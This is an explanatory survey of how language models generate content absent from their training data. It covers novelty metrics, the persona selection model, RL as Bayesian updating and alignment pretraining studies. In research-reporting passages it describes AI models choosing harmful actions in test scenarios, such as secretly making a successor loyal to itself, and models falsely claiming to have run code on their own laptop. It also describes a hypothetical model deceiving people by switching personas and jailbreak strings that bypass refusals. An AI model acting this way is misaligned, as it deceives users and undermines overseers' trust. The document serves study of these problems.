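# How language models come to produce content absent from their training data through fine-tuning and user interaction

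## What it means for content to be absent from the training data

Large language models write by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. They learn to do this from an enormous collection of documents, yet much of what they write appears nowhere in those documents, including sentences nobody had written, facts nobody had recorded, and phrases that human writers seldom use. Such material often becomes more common, or changes in kind, after developers train a model further, and again when users talk with it at length. Researchers disagree about where it comes from, partly over the evidence and partly because "absent from the training data" can mean several things.

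### How a model learns, and where new material can enter

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During pretraining, developers feed the model real documents and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. These documents make up the pretraining corpus, which is what people usually mean by a model's training data. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents fluently but does not reliably answer questions.

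Fine-tuning is any further training of the weights. Developers call it post-training when the aim is an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, still by predicting the next token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as RL in which a fixed rule-based checker replaces that second model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

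These stages differ greatly in size. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts the tokens used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose data is public: 4,575 billion in pretraining, 34 billion in a "midtraining" stage of selected material, and 1.6 billion in post-training. Post-training therefore accounts for about one token in 2,900. The stages also overlap in content. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes the institute's next model, reports that instructions and worked reasoning were deliberately included in midtraining to prepare for later training, so the base model had already been trained on assistant-style text before fine-tuning.

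After training ends, the model takes in new text through its context window, the stretch of tokens it can process at once. The window holds the user's messages, any pasted documents and the model's earlier replies. All of this text can affect the model's next prediction without changing its weights. Researchers call the use of such information in-context learning.

New material can enter the weights through fine-tuning examples that contain something the corpus lacked. It can also enter through the reward, without anyone having written the text. The model produces a phrasing by chance, the phrasing scores well, and training makes it more frequent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a small case in which the company removed a reward signal that favoured goblins after its models began mentioning them too often. Material can also enter through the conversation. If a user pastes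 in the minutes of yesterday's meeting, the model's summary will contain facts that no stage of training could have supplied.

### Four kinds of absence

Exact wording is the easiest thing for a corpus to lack. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) generated text with Pythia-12B, an older model with a public training corpus of 334 billion tokens, and found that 93% of the ten-token sequences in that text occurred nowhere in the corpus. For human writing from after the corpus's cutoff date, the figure was 98%, so the model's result is no sign of unusual invention.

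A sentence can be worded in a new way and still repeat an idea from the training data, so absence of meaning is a stricter condition than absence of wording. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) asked two versions of SmolLM2, a small open model, what happens if you swallow gum. The base model replied that swallowing gum is not harmful, an answer very close in meaning to passages in its training corpus. The instruction-tuned version warned of a digestive blockage and advised people with digestive conditions to take particular care. The semantic similarity between that answer and the corpus was about half that of typical human reference answers.

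A fact can be absent from the training data even when the wording and meaning of the sentence that states it are ordinary. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a village councillor whom no document mentions, and the model answers "14 March". The answer resembles thousands of sentences in the corpus that give other people's birthdays, and only the fact is absent. Unless the guess was lucky, the claim is false, and people usually call such a claim a hallucination. But absent content can also be true, such as a correct result published after the corpus was collected, and some false claims, such as popular myths, appear in the corpus many times.

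Finally, a model may habitually use common words in a way that is uncommon in its training data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models with prompts as simple as "Write a story". The name Elias appeared 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in contemporary English novels and 4.0 in the fiction in the pretraining data of OLMo 3, one of the four models. Just over half the stories contained a lighthouse. Neither word is new, and a corpus of several trillion tokens very probably includes a lighthouse keeper called Elias, but it contains nothing like this preference for the name. The name's raw frequency in later training does not explain the preference either, since the rate in OLMo 3's post-training fiction was 52.7, far above the novels but still far below the model stories.

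These distinctions matter because evidence about one kind of absence is often weak evidence about another. If a search finds no copy of a sentence, the corpus may still contain the same claim in other words. Finding the word "lighthouse" thousands of times doesn't explain why a model would put a lighthouse in half of its stories.

### Why zero probability is the wrong test

It would be tidy to say that content lies outside a model when the model gives it a probability of zero. But as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out, that almost never happens. The function that turns scores into probabilities, the softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

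p(token) = exp(score of token) / sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

An exponential is never zero, so every token gets some probability, and so does every finite string of tokens, including next year's newspapers. If zero were the test, no later training could ever add anything, and arithmetic would settle the question before anyone ran an experiment. (Software that discards unlikely tokens while sampling does create real zeros, but those come from the sampling settings, and a user can change them.)

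The probabilities in question can be absurdly small. A string of 100 tokens, each with a one-in-ten chance, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and nobody will ever see it by sampling. The usable test is effective support: the outputs that a model produces often enough for someone to find them within a realistic number of samples. Let s be the probability that a single sampled answer is a success, and let n be the number of independent samples. The chance of seeing at least one success is then

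1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If the chance s that a single sample succeeds is one in a thousand, 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of including at least one success, but that falls to about 0.1% if s is one in a million. Wu and colleagues apply this to questions with checkable answers. They count a question as part of a model's "empirical support" if at least one of n answers passes the check, and they used between 256 and 16,384 samples per question, depending on the test. Such results usually appear as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

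Effective support is a matter of degree and depends on how many samples are drawn. An answer that a researcher misses in 1,000 attempts might appear in a million, and a service that sends a hundred million replies a day would produce a one-in-a-million output about a hundred times daily. A claim that a base model "cannot" do something therefore needs to specify the number of samples and the sampling method. Further training can also make a practically invisible answer routine, even though the answer was, strictly speaking, already possible. Much of the disagreement between the rival accounts is over whether this counts as learning something new.

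### Searching for the words

When a developer publishes the training corpus, anyone can check whether it contains a given text. The simplest measure of novelty is the share of n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in a model's output that do not appear in the corpus. Merrill and colleagues illustrate it using single letters as tokens. If the corpus is "hello" and "world" and the output is "lloyd", one of the output's five letters is new (the y), as are two of its four pairs, two of its three triples and both of its four-letter runs. Novelty always rises with n, so a novelty figure means little without its n and some human text for comparison.

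The choice of human text also matters. Merrill and colleagues first tried documents set aside from the same collection as the corpus, but a quarter of them shared a run of 50 tokens with it, a sign of duplicates, so they compared Pythia with human text written after the cutoff instead. Slightly more of the model's token pairs were novel (8% against 5%), but fewer of its runs longer than four tokens were. Larger models copied more, as did models sampled with settings that favour the likeliest tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of ten-token runs that were novel fell from 93% to 71%. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), an earlier study of smaller models, found the opposite pattern, with models less novel than people in short phrases and more novel in phrases of over six words. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of model and data may explain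 the difference.

A finer measure avoids fixing n in advance. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a sorted index over 5 trillion tokens of text in which a computer can count a phrase of any length within milliseconds. To judge how expected a token is, the method takes all the text before it and looks for that text in the corpus. If there is no match, it drops the earliest token and tries again, and it continues until what remains does occur. This is back-off to the longest matching phrase. The estimate is then

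P(next token) = count(matching phrase followed by that token) / count(matching phrase)

Suppose a story contains the words "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", and the longest run of words just before "chairs" that also appears in the corpus is "embarrassed the". The probability of "chairs" is then the share of times "embarrassed the" is followed by "chairs" in the corpus. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines these probabilities over a whole expression into its perplexity, the inverse of their geometric mean. High perplexity means that those words rarely or never appear in that order in the corpus.

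They then tested whether perplexity predicts which expressions readers find creative. Twenty-six professional writers read passages by people and by models and made 8,618 judgements of whether an expression made sense by itself, fitted its context and struck them as original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. The odds of that roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in perplexity. Even so, about 91% of the expressions in the most novel quarter did not qualify as creative. GPT-5's whisper that embarrassed the chairs was among the highly novel expressions that failed in context. The line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" scored low for novelty, but a writer singled it out as creative.

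Most of the novel but uncreative expressions behind the 91% figure were presumably plain prose that happened to be new, since the writers marked only 8% of all expressions in the study as unfit for their context. But in the two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context. Human writing showed no such trend.

Exact search also misses sources that are in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model, found sequences it could complete word for word, deleted those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments had survived the deletion, and some sequences were simple patterns such as counting. With a stricter filter that also removed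 partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code. OLMoTrace, which searches a model's full training data for exact matches, often failed to rank the true source of longer snippets first after the variables were renamed. Even when a search finds a match, Liu and colleagues, who built OLMoTrace, warn against treating the matching document as the cause of the output.

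### Searching for the meaning

To catch paraphrase, Davydov and colleagues replace matching words with distance between meanings. A separate model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar content point in similar directions. The semantic novelty of an output y is its distance from the nearest passage d in the corpus C:

novelty(y) = minimum over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

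Here φ is the embedding and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. In practice, a fast search fetches the 100 likeliest passages for each output, and a more exact model compares them in pieces of 50 to 500 tokens. The researchers then divide each similarity score by the median score of comparable human text. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the corpus as typical human writing is, and a lower result means it is more novel.

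SmolLM scored about 1 when given the opening of a human document to continue. Without a prompt, SmolLM and SmolLM2 both stayed closer to the corpus, even over passages of hundreds of tokens, where there are almost no exact matches. Answers to school mathematics problems were less novel than answers to general questions, as one would expect when there are few ways to write a correct solution. The instruction-trained versions were generally more novel than their base models, most clearly in SmolLM2, even when the researchers kept only answers that passed a test of correctness or quality.

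That last result bears directly on fine-tuning, but the index covered only the pretraining corpus, so an answer taken from the instruction data would also have scored as novel. Davydov and colleagues leave the cause of the result open. They also acknowledge that nonsense is trivially novel by this measure, which is why they filtered for correctness. The swallowed gum example suggests that the filter was imperfect. The reference answer was that gum passes through the digestive system, yet the warning about blockages scored as both novel and correct, although it implies that gum can get stuck.

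Embeddings can also fail in the opposite direction, by making a new claim look like one already in the corpus. "Swallowing gum is harmful" and "swallowing gum is not harmful" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an embedding may well place them close together. The made-up birthday would probably go unnoticed for the same reason.

Measures based on wording give conflicting results on whether post-training makes text more or less original. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings. In all five kinds of writing they tested, the post-trained text shared shorter runs of words with a large collection of web text than the base models' text did. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) estimates how much of a text could be rebuilt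 from snippets found on the web, and reports that RLHF lowered its originality score by 30.1% on average. The second method counts near-matches as well as exact ones, and the texts were different, so both findings may be correct. Neither shows that post-training makes models more or less original in general.

### When nobody outside can see the corpus

All of these methods need the training corpus, which the companies behind the most widely used models do not publish. Saakyan and colleagues could estimate novelty only imprecisely for GPT-5 and Claude, because they compared the models' output with text that the models may not have been trained on. Anand and colleagues likewise describe their web collection as a stand-in for the training data. Hamilton and Mimno found Elias in stories from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but could trace him only through OLMo 3's data. They suggest, by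 inference, that the other companies trained on similar preference data.

The problem extends to "open-weight" models, which anyone can download but whose training data is often private. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open work on RLVR had started from such models. If the hidden data already contained the test questions, a model could appear to gain an ability from RL when it was only recalling memorized answers, and even a meaningless reward could seem to work. For their RL experiments, they removed overlaps between the RL questions and the earlier training data. Most claims about what commercial models gained from each training stage lack such a control and rest on comparisons of behaviour before and after training or on analogy with smaller open models.

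There are three competing explanations of this evidence, which differ on where the absent content comes from. In the first, later training selects behaviors that the model learned in pretraining but rarely showed, and makes them reliable. In the second, later training teaches the model predictive structure that the base model lacked, and stores it in the weights. In the third, the weights don't change, and the new material comes from the user's words and the model's own earlier replies in the conversation.

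## The view that later training selects from what pretraining already taught

A pretraining corpus has many millions of authors, some careful, some careless, some writing in the voice of a villain or a family doctor. To predict their text well, a model has to infer from the opening of a document what sort of person is writing, because that affects what comes next. People who hold the selection view think that most of what a fine-tuned model writes depends on this skill. They think later training determines which kind of writer the model imitates by default. The model then imitates that writer even in situations that no document covers, so it can produce new text from habits it learned in pretraining.

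### From predicting authors to playing an assistant

Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model trained only on text can infer the likely author's beliefs, goals and other properties, and that these inferences shape what it writes next. In an essay the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its output to the things those laws govern. The blogger Scott Alexander applied this idea to fine-tuning in his 2023 post *janus simulators*, writing that if developers punish a model for simulating bad characters, it will start simulating good ones. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and others, also describes a chatbot's behaviour as role-play. In *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that the first AI assistants had almost nothing to imitate, since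 their training data contained no conversations with such a system. Later models can learn the role from text about earlier ones.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three Anthropic researchers, developed this idea into a named theory in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they claim no originality for the basic idea. They use "persona" to mean a character that a model can simulate, and the Assistant is the persona that answers in a chat. In their theory, pretraining gives the model a distribution of possible Assistants, some helpful and others rude or manipulative. Post-training makes some of these more likely and fills in their traits, and the text of a conversation narrows the range further. The theory also allows post-training to teach new skills. For example, no character in the pretraining data knew how to call software tools in Anthropic's own format, so the model has to learn the format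 in post-training, as another fact about the Assistant.

This view easily explains some odd claims by AI assistants. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. It is hard to see why a developer would reward either claim, but a human worker might write either one. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Because the researchers' phrase had already introduced a secret goal, the case is evidence about where the paperclips came from but little evidence about whether the model had any such aim.

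### Fine-tuning as evidence about the author

The strictest version of the selection view treats fine-tuning as conditioning, in the sense used in probability theory. The base model starts with a spread of guesses about who is writing. Each training example then counts as evidence, and the guesses that predicted it gain weight at the expense of the others. Bayes's rule gives the size of the change for any two candidate authors:

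new odds = old odds × (probability of the example from author A / probability of the example from author B)

Suppose a base model assigns odds of 1 to 999 that answers to coding questions come from a careless author rather than a careful one. A developer fine-tunes it on sloppy answers, each of which the careless author is three times as likely to write as the careful one. Five examples multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which gives the careless author a probability of about 20%. Ten examples multiply the original odds by 59,049, which raises them to about 59 to 1 and the probability to about 98%.

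The change also affects behaviour that none of the ten examples showed. Suppose that the careless author invents a reference in 40% of answers that need one, and the careful author in 1%. Averaged over both authors, the model would invent references in about 1% of such answers before fine-tuning and about 39% afterwards, even though no example contained a reference. Marks and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere.

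The calculation assumes only two possible authors and ten independent examples. Real fine-tuning adjusts weights in small steps, and the result need not match Bayes's rule. Training on the same ten examples five times will usually change the model more than training on them once, though a strict Bayesian would learn nothing from the repeats. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, and their theory does not depend on it.

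### What a reward does to probabilities

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) shows that a common form of reinforcement learning has the same mathematics as updating on evidence. The resemblance to evidence about an author is less obvious here, because the developer supplies a score and no example answers. In this form, the developer rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

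Let p₀(x) be the probability that the starting model gives to an output x, p(x) the probability after training, r(x) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training aims to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p₀(x)]

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. Since r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), the two sums combine:

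J(p) = −β Σ p(x) log [p(x) / (p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

The products p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) do not add up to 1, so we divide each by their total, Z, to get a proper distribution, p*(x). The quantity then becomes

J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p*)

Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best possible p is therefore p* itself:

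new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof along these lines. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) also sets out the Bayesian reading, in which the starting model is the prior and the exponential serves as the evidence. The factor of 59,049 from the ten sloppy examples corresponds to an advantage in reward/β of about 11.

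The exponential allows very large changes. For example, if an output has a probability of one in a million and every other output gets a reward of zero, raising its probability to one half requires exp(reward/β) to be about a million, which means reward/β is about 13.8. With a reward of 1, β would be about 0.07. An output with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever the reward, but the softmax never produces an exact zero, so the formula excludes nothing outright. Even a string with a starting probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would reach one half if reward/β were about 230.

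The formula describes the end point of ideal training. Real training is unlikely to reach that point and may never come close, because RL can reward only what the model writes, and the model will almost certainly never write an answer far outside its effective support. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance.

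The formula is also weaker support for selection than it appears. Setting the reward to β log [p(x)/p₀(x)] turns the old distribution p₀ into any new distribution p that a developer might want, including one in which the model has mastered a skill it previously lacked. The formula would therefore fit a model that learned something new just as well as one that only changed character. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at what changes inside the model, or alter the pretraining data and see what happens to the assistant.

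### Internal features that carry over

If post-training mainly selects from what pretraining taught, a fine-tuned model should still use its base model's internal mechanisms. Researchers can check this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate "features", each active on a limited range of text. Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which autoencoders trained on a base model also worked well on its post-trained version. They also cite work on features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, which activate when people in ordinary documents show those traits. When researchers artificially activated these features, the assistant showed the same traits. Another cited study found that a direction associated with being the Assistant already exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful human characters.

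*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines when such directions form. The researchers took 17 snapshots of OLMo-3-7B during pretraining and had each one continue text about a character with a given trait, such as cruelty, and about a character with the opposite trait. The difference in average internal activity between the two cases gave a direction for the trait. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early directions to the activity of the finished, post-trained model still pushed it towards the trait. Post-training weakened some traits, and for cruelty and sycophancy the drop came mostly in the DPO stage.

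The early directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end of pretraining, and humour had barely emerged by then. Still, the results make it unlikely that post-training builds traits like cruelty from nothing. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) also reports that simple classifiers can detect emotions as accurately from the internal activity of base models as from that of instruction-tuned ones. But later training can change existing effects unevenly. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports that training sometimes made a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute, although the effects generally kept their direction.

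All of this evidence may be biased, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. Features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later, in which case current methods would mostly find the inherited ones. Shared features also show only that the fine-tuned model reuses parts of the base model. It could still have learned a new skill by combining those parts in a way the base model never did.

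### Changing what the corpus contains about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this more directly by changing the corpus. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary data. Another used data with most discussion of AI filtered out, which affected about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems facing high-stakes choices behaved either well or badly. All four then went through identical post-training, with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

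The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions. Each described a situation that an AI might face and offered a safe action and a harmful but tempting one, such as secretly making a successor system loyal to itself. The researchers drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and the other 1,503 from textbooks. They based the synthetic documents on the scenarios in the article questions, and none of the documents covered the textbook questions. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. In the last column, the prompt included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

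| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last row is good evidence for selection. Documents that made up about 1% of the corpus changed how the base model expected an AI to act, including in situations the documents did not cover. A large gap between the models remained after they all received the same post-training.

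The row for badly behaved AI is harder to explain. Those documents made the base model slightly worse, yet after post-training it chose the harmful action less often than the model trained on ordinary data. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that descriptions of malign AI lead to a more malign assistant, but that was true only when Tice and colleagues added the documents late. Models trained on them only in midtraining or in a final 1% of training chose the harmful action 42% and 43% of the time after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. That would fit a selection account, since a model may need to have learned a bad character clearly before post-training can steer it away from that character. It would also mean that counting the good and bad examples in a corpus is not enough to predict an assistant's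 behaviour.

The effects were narrower than one might expect if the documents had changed the models' whole character. The base models differed little on a standard test of broad personality traits. Stories about admirable AI characters also worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes choices, which counts somewhat against Marks and colleagues' recommendation to add stories and other descriptions of good AI role models. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once and did not use RL, and their test had models choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

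Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a different effect of timing in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). They added short first-person reflections to about 10% of pretraining documents, written as comments on the text by the assistant character the model would later adopt. In models with 3 billion parameters, spreading the reflections throughout pretraining changed which values the assistant put first and led to safer choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Adding them only at the end had neither effect, though it did make the model harder to trick into harmful answers. Tice and colleagues, in contrast, got most of their benefit from late insertion. The two studies used different documents and tests, so it is still unclear when a character becomes hard to change. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefits shrank if the post-training answers did not match the character from pretraining,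 so pretraining has to make the right persona available and post-training has to select it.

### How little evidence can overturn a preference

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how earlier training affects the results of later training, in a setup close to the calculation with the two authors. Their models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run. Before fine-tuning, one model was trained on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules, and another on text about dispatchers who maximised profit. Both were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit model chose profit 92% of the time. Conditioning predicts this, because examples that fit both motives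 equally well should leave the odds between them unchanged.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's from 92% to 46%. This weakens the hope that good values from earlier training will survive small mistakes later. It is less damaging to the selection view because the other 98% of the examples carried no information about motive. Even if each of the 164 were 1.1 times more likely under the opposite motive, together they would multiply the odds of that motive by about six million.

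Other results in the study fit this view less well. The charter model that had switched to profit still endorsed the charter in ordinary chat about as often as the one that had not, so its stated values no longer matched its choices. The persona selection model does not require a single consistent Assistant, but the more its characters can vary between settings, the less it predicts. The researchers also repeated the ambiguous training with RL in another model. When that model answered without written reasoning, the charter text raised charter-following by only 8% over a control, compared with 34% under supervised fine-tuning. Both motives earned the same reward, so pure reweighting should have preserved the earlier preference. Perhaps picking the cheapest ship was easier to learn, but then the training method was shaping the result along with the prior.

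### Mistakes that no human character would make

Marks and colleagues discuss several kinds of behaviour that seem to count against their theory because it is hard to imagine a person showing any of them. Models that can do advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its private reasoning that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Automated searches have also found meaningless strings of characters that can get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

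Their reply separates a character from its author. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have intended the mistake or may not know the right figure. Similarly, a model may try to simulate a competent Assistant but lack the ability to do it well. They compare using the meaningless strings to getting the author drunk, which would change how a character behaves without changing who the character is supposed to be.

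This is a reasonable explanation of the miscounted letters, since the model processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. But if human-like behaviour supports the theory and all other behaviour counts as a failed attempt to be human-like, no observation can count against the theory. The explanation is more convincing when there is separate evidence that the model lacks the relevant ability. In the case of 3 + 5 = 8, the model had just worked out the right answer. Marks and colleagues guess that it had learned both to say "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and to be knowledgeable, and could not combine the two.

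### How much lies outside the persona

Some features of post-trained models do appear to be new. Marks and colleagues cite comparisons that found features specific to these models, involving refusal, responses to false information, questions about the model's emotions and the markers that separate turns in a chat. In one comparison, such features made up less than 1% of the total, but they could still have a large effect, since a single feature that controls refusal could change many answers. Marks and colleagues say they do not know whether these features extend the Assistant or were learned from scratch.

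Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly behave like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", it treated the sentence as part of a programming file and wrote the rest of the file. But Marks and colleagues found an exception when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message they had written in a user's voice. The message assigned a harmless probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and a program for poisoning a city's water if it came up tails, and it broke off just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome with the more agreeable task, while its base model typically gave each outcome about a 50% chance.

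The Assistant was not speaking in that text, so its character should not have affected the coin. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits might affect everything the model writes, or that the model might have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would want. They are most worried by the possibility that the model has preferences of its own, separate from any character. They conclude that a post-trained model is not purely a predictor of text, but that the experiment does not settle which explanation is right.

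They also describe a way for a model to deceive people without any of its characters lying. For example, a model might be able to simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a developer trains it to be well informed but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be sincere in saying he didn't know about them, but the model would be deceiving people by switching to him. Pretraining would have supplied both characters, but a researcher who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

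The theory may also become less accurate as post-training grows. RL can produce skilled, goal-directed behaviour without human text, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from random starting weights, so enough of it could presumably do the same in a language model. Marks and colleagues note mixed results from direct tests of whether fine-tuning adds abilities. In these tests, models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers but apparently learned chess skills from scratch. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, lists as open questions how complete the theory is and whether it will remain accurate as post-training gets longer and more intensive. Post-training increased substantially during 2025, and by early 2026 Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory becoming a worse guide. They describe this as an intuition and think the theory could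 plausibly become much less useful.

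## The view that later training adds what the model did not have

In 2017, DeepMind researchers trained networks with random starting weights to play chess, shogi and Go. The networks were given the rules but no human games, and they improved by playing against themselves until they were better than any person. As Marks and colleagues note, this process had no pretraining to draw on, so training alone can create skill.

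It is harder to say how often RL adds new abilities to language models than to game programs, because the two learn under different conditions. A game program that plays a copy of itself always has an equally strong opponent, so even random moves sometimes win and RL has something to reward from the start. A language model that cannot solve a hard problem by combining skills it already has may fail every attempt, which leaves RL nothing to reward. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because someone else has already written the right answers. Most of the clear evidence that later training adds something the model lacked comes from supervised fine-tuning.

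Researchers call the two possibilities elicitation and teaching. Elicitation makes a model reliably show a behaviour that it could already produce but rarely did. Teaching adds predictive structure that the model lacked to its weights. The difference matters for safety because someone with a few examples and little computing power may be able to elicit a dangerous skill, while teaching one from nothing takes many more examples and much more computing power.

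### Counting the bits

Test scores cannot distinguish fine-tuning that teaches a model a new ability from fine-tuning that elicits one it already had. Two models might both score zero on multiplication before fine-tuning, one because it cannot multiply and the other because it can but replies "this is a multiplication problem" instead of giving the answer, and both might score 90% afterwards. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much information a model takes from its training examples during fine-tuning.

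The measure relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, an ideal code based on its predictions needs −log₂ p bits to transmit that answer. An answer with a probability of one quarter takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of one half takes 1 bit. This number of bits is also the model's loss on the example, which training is meant to reduce.

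Imagine that Alice has a set of questions with their answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have identical copies of a model. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it to Bob. Both then train their copies on that example in exactly the same way, and Alice encodes the second answer with the updated model. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the bits she sent are the total cost of the answers. Part of that cost would remain however long they trained, because even the final model cannot predict new answers perfectly. The excess description length (EDL) is what is left after subtracting that part:

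EDL = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) − n × final test loss

Each loss in the brackets is the model's loss on an example just before it trains on that example. The final test loss is the average loss on new examples after training. For instance, if Alice sends four answers using 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, she sends 4 bits in total. If the final model needs 0.5 bits for each new answer, four new answers would take 2 bits. The model has therefore absorbed 2 bits, 1.5 from the first example and 0.5 from the second.

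Memorising the training set does not raise the EDL, because the amount subtracted is measured on new examples. If the training answers are random choices among four options, each takes about 2 bits to encode. A new random answer still takes at least 2 bits after any amount of training, so the EDL is about zero. Donoway and colleagues found the same result when they shuffled the labels in real tasks. The EDL can be negative if training makes the model worse at predicting new answers.

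### What elicitation and teaching should look like

The calculation with the careful and careless authors shows how little information pure selection requires. If a model starts with a one-in-1,000 chance that the careless author is writing and updates by Bayes's rule, learning that this author is the right one takes on average no more than log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however many examples the model sees. For an author with a starting probability of one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits. Real training is less efficient than Bayes's rule, so it can exceed these limits. Still, a task that takes many thousands of bits to learn probably involves more than selecting a character the model already had.

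The size of the training set also helps indicate how much a model has absorbed from training. Two hypothetical models both start with a loss of 2 bits on a task and end with a loss of 0.5. Model A's loss drops after five examples and Model B's only after 1,000, so Model A has absorbed 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 bits and Model B has absorbed 1,500. The table shows the EDL per example for training sets of different sizes.

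| Training examples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 bits | 0 bits |
| 500 | 0.015 bits | 0 bits |
| 2,000 | 0.004 bits | 0.75 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 bits | 0.15 bits |

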